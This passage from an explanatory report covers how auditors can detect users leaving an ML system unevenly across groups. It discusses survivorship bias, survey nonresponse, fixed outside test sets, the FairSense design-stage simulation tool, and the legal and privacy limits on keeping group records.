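An auditor would first need the number of newcomers from each group in every period to detect departures. If a group's share of users falls from 20% to 16% while its share of newcomers stays at 20%, its members must be leaving faster than others. If its share of newcomers falls too, something such as a rival's advertising or former users' complaints is discouraging people in the group from joining.

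The auditor would then follow each month's newcomers and record what share of each group stays, especially in the first few months. The auditor should also report each group's loss separately for newcomers, established users and people in their last month. In the example, the rates for newcomers and leavers would both be 30% in the long run, and the difference from the overall 16.7% would show how much survivorship had made the model's performance look better than it was.

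It is hard to learn why people left by asking them, because few will answer and those who do may have stronger feelings than the rest. Suppose errors caused half of all departures, and 30% of the people who left because of errors answer a survey, compared with 10% of the others. Errors would then be the reason given in 75% of the answers. Paying a small random sample to respond would give a better estimate than sending everyone a form. The developer can also check whether people's last sessions contained more errors than usual.

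Finally, the auditor would test the model on people outside the user base, including those who left and those who never joined. For a speech recogniser, this means keeping a fixed collection of recordings from speakers chosen to represent potential users. The score on that collection changes only when the model does, so in the example it would stay at 30% every month. The collection would need occasional new recordings, since the way people speak to machines changes.

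This test is much harder for a lender, which can collect applications from outsiders but can't learn whether they would have repaid. The lender could instead use defaults on other accounts, as Hardt and colleagues did. It could also approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject, although some would then take on debts they couldn't repay.

### Simulating departures before launch

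An audit can find a problem only after some people have left. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for looking for such problems at the design stage. The developer specifies what it controls, such as the type of model and the approval policy, and what it is unsure of, such as how far a default lowers a credit score. The tool then simulates many possible histories for each combination. It measures how much a chosen fairness gap grows, repeating the runs until the estimated average is precise enough.

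A regression then estimates how much each choice or unknown contributes to that growth. Developers can use these estimates to decide which assumptions to investigate. The number of combinations can be very large, so FairSense can run a subset in which every pair or every triple of settings appears at least once. In a lending example with 768 combinations, testing 135 of them took 24 minutes instead of 2.3 hours and ranked the most important factors in almost the same order.

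| Case study | What mattered most | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | Whether the lender maximised profit or used equal opportunity | 77% |
| Risk scores for opioid misuse | Which of two types of model made the predictions | 97% |
| Predictive policing | How many crimes police discovered outside predicted hotspots | 69% |

In the lending study, the gap in approval rates grew by more than five points on average in about 45% of combinations. The gap grew less when the lender maximised profit than when it used equal opportunity. The study describes the profit-maximising lender as fairer in the long term, but its measure subtracts the gap at the start. A lender whose gap was 30 points throughout would score zero, while one whose gap rose from 5 points to 15 would score ten. The result therefore shows that fairness deteriorated more under equal opportunity, but doesn't establish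 that the final gap was larger.

She and colleagues didn't compare the simulations with real outcomes, which they say would be extremely difficult and ethically questionable. They point out that their findings agree with earlier analyses, including Liu and colleagues' work on lending. This agreement is weak support, because they took the data and the assumptions about how scores change from some of the same research. A simulation can still help identify which uncertainties matter, even if its forecasts are wrong.

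None of the settings in the three case studies controls whether people leave. FairSense could model departures, since it already has a function that determines which members of the population reach the system in each round. A developer could make that function depend on earlier errors or rejections, and treat the reason for leaving as another unknown. If the ranking of policies changed with the reason, as it does in Zhang and colleagues' model, the developer would know to study the reason before launch. The fairness measure would have to cover the whole population, including people who had left, or the simulation would have survivorship bias too.

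### What it costs to keep track

All these records require some way to identify which group each person belongs to, including people who no longer use the product. In the US, some existing sources of this information may disappear, because EEOC (2026) proposed in July to end the reports in which employers count their workforce by race and sex. Employers collect data on applicants under separate guidelines from 1978. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, reports that the government renewed its approval for this collection until June 2029, and advises federal contractors to continue it. If the EEOC proposal takes effect, an auditor could still compare who applied, but would find it harder to see from official reports whether a group was disappearing from the workforce.

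Keeping such records also reduces the privacy of the people in them. Someone who abandons a speech recogniser may not want the company to keep their recordings, and privacy law may entitle them to have these deleted. The company could count departures by storing monthly totals for each group and deleting the individual records, but it could not then investigate a new explanation later. The EU AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided they delete the data afterwards. This deletion requirement suits a single correction better than tracking the same groups for years.

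The coin-flip survey that Li and colleagues suggest would protect people's privacy, but it would make changes harder to detect because half the answers are random. To reliably detect a fall in a group's share from 20% to 16%, a company would need to survey about 1,400 people both before and after the change if they answered directly. With the coin flips, it would need almost 9,000 each time.

Even with good data, the auditor may not know whether the model, a rival product or a price rise caused the departures. Comparing groups over the same period removes only the causes that affect everyone equally. A plaintiff who claims disparate impact under US employment law generally has to show that a particular practice caused the disparity, so a falling number of applicants would be a reason to investigate but not enough to win a case.

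Companies may prefer not to know which groups have left. For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 people who built recommender systems at seven large technology companies. They found that practitioners had little time for fairness work and struggled with systems whose outputs affect their future data. Citing earlier research, they note that companies may avoid testing for unfairness when no law requires it, because a bad result could increase their legal liability. A record of which groups left and how badly the model had served them would be particularly useful to a plaintiff.

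A legal duty to report departures would reduce this problem, because companies could no longer avoid the risk by not tracking them. But a company could then raise its retention rate by making accounts harder to cancel. An auditor would therefore have to count active users rather than open accounts, and check the figures against the quality of service for people who don't use the product.
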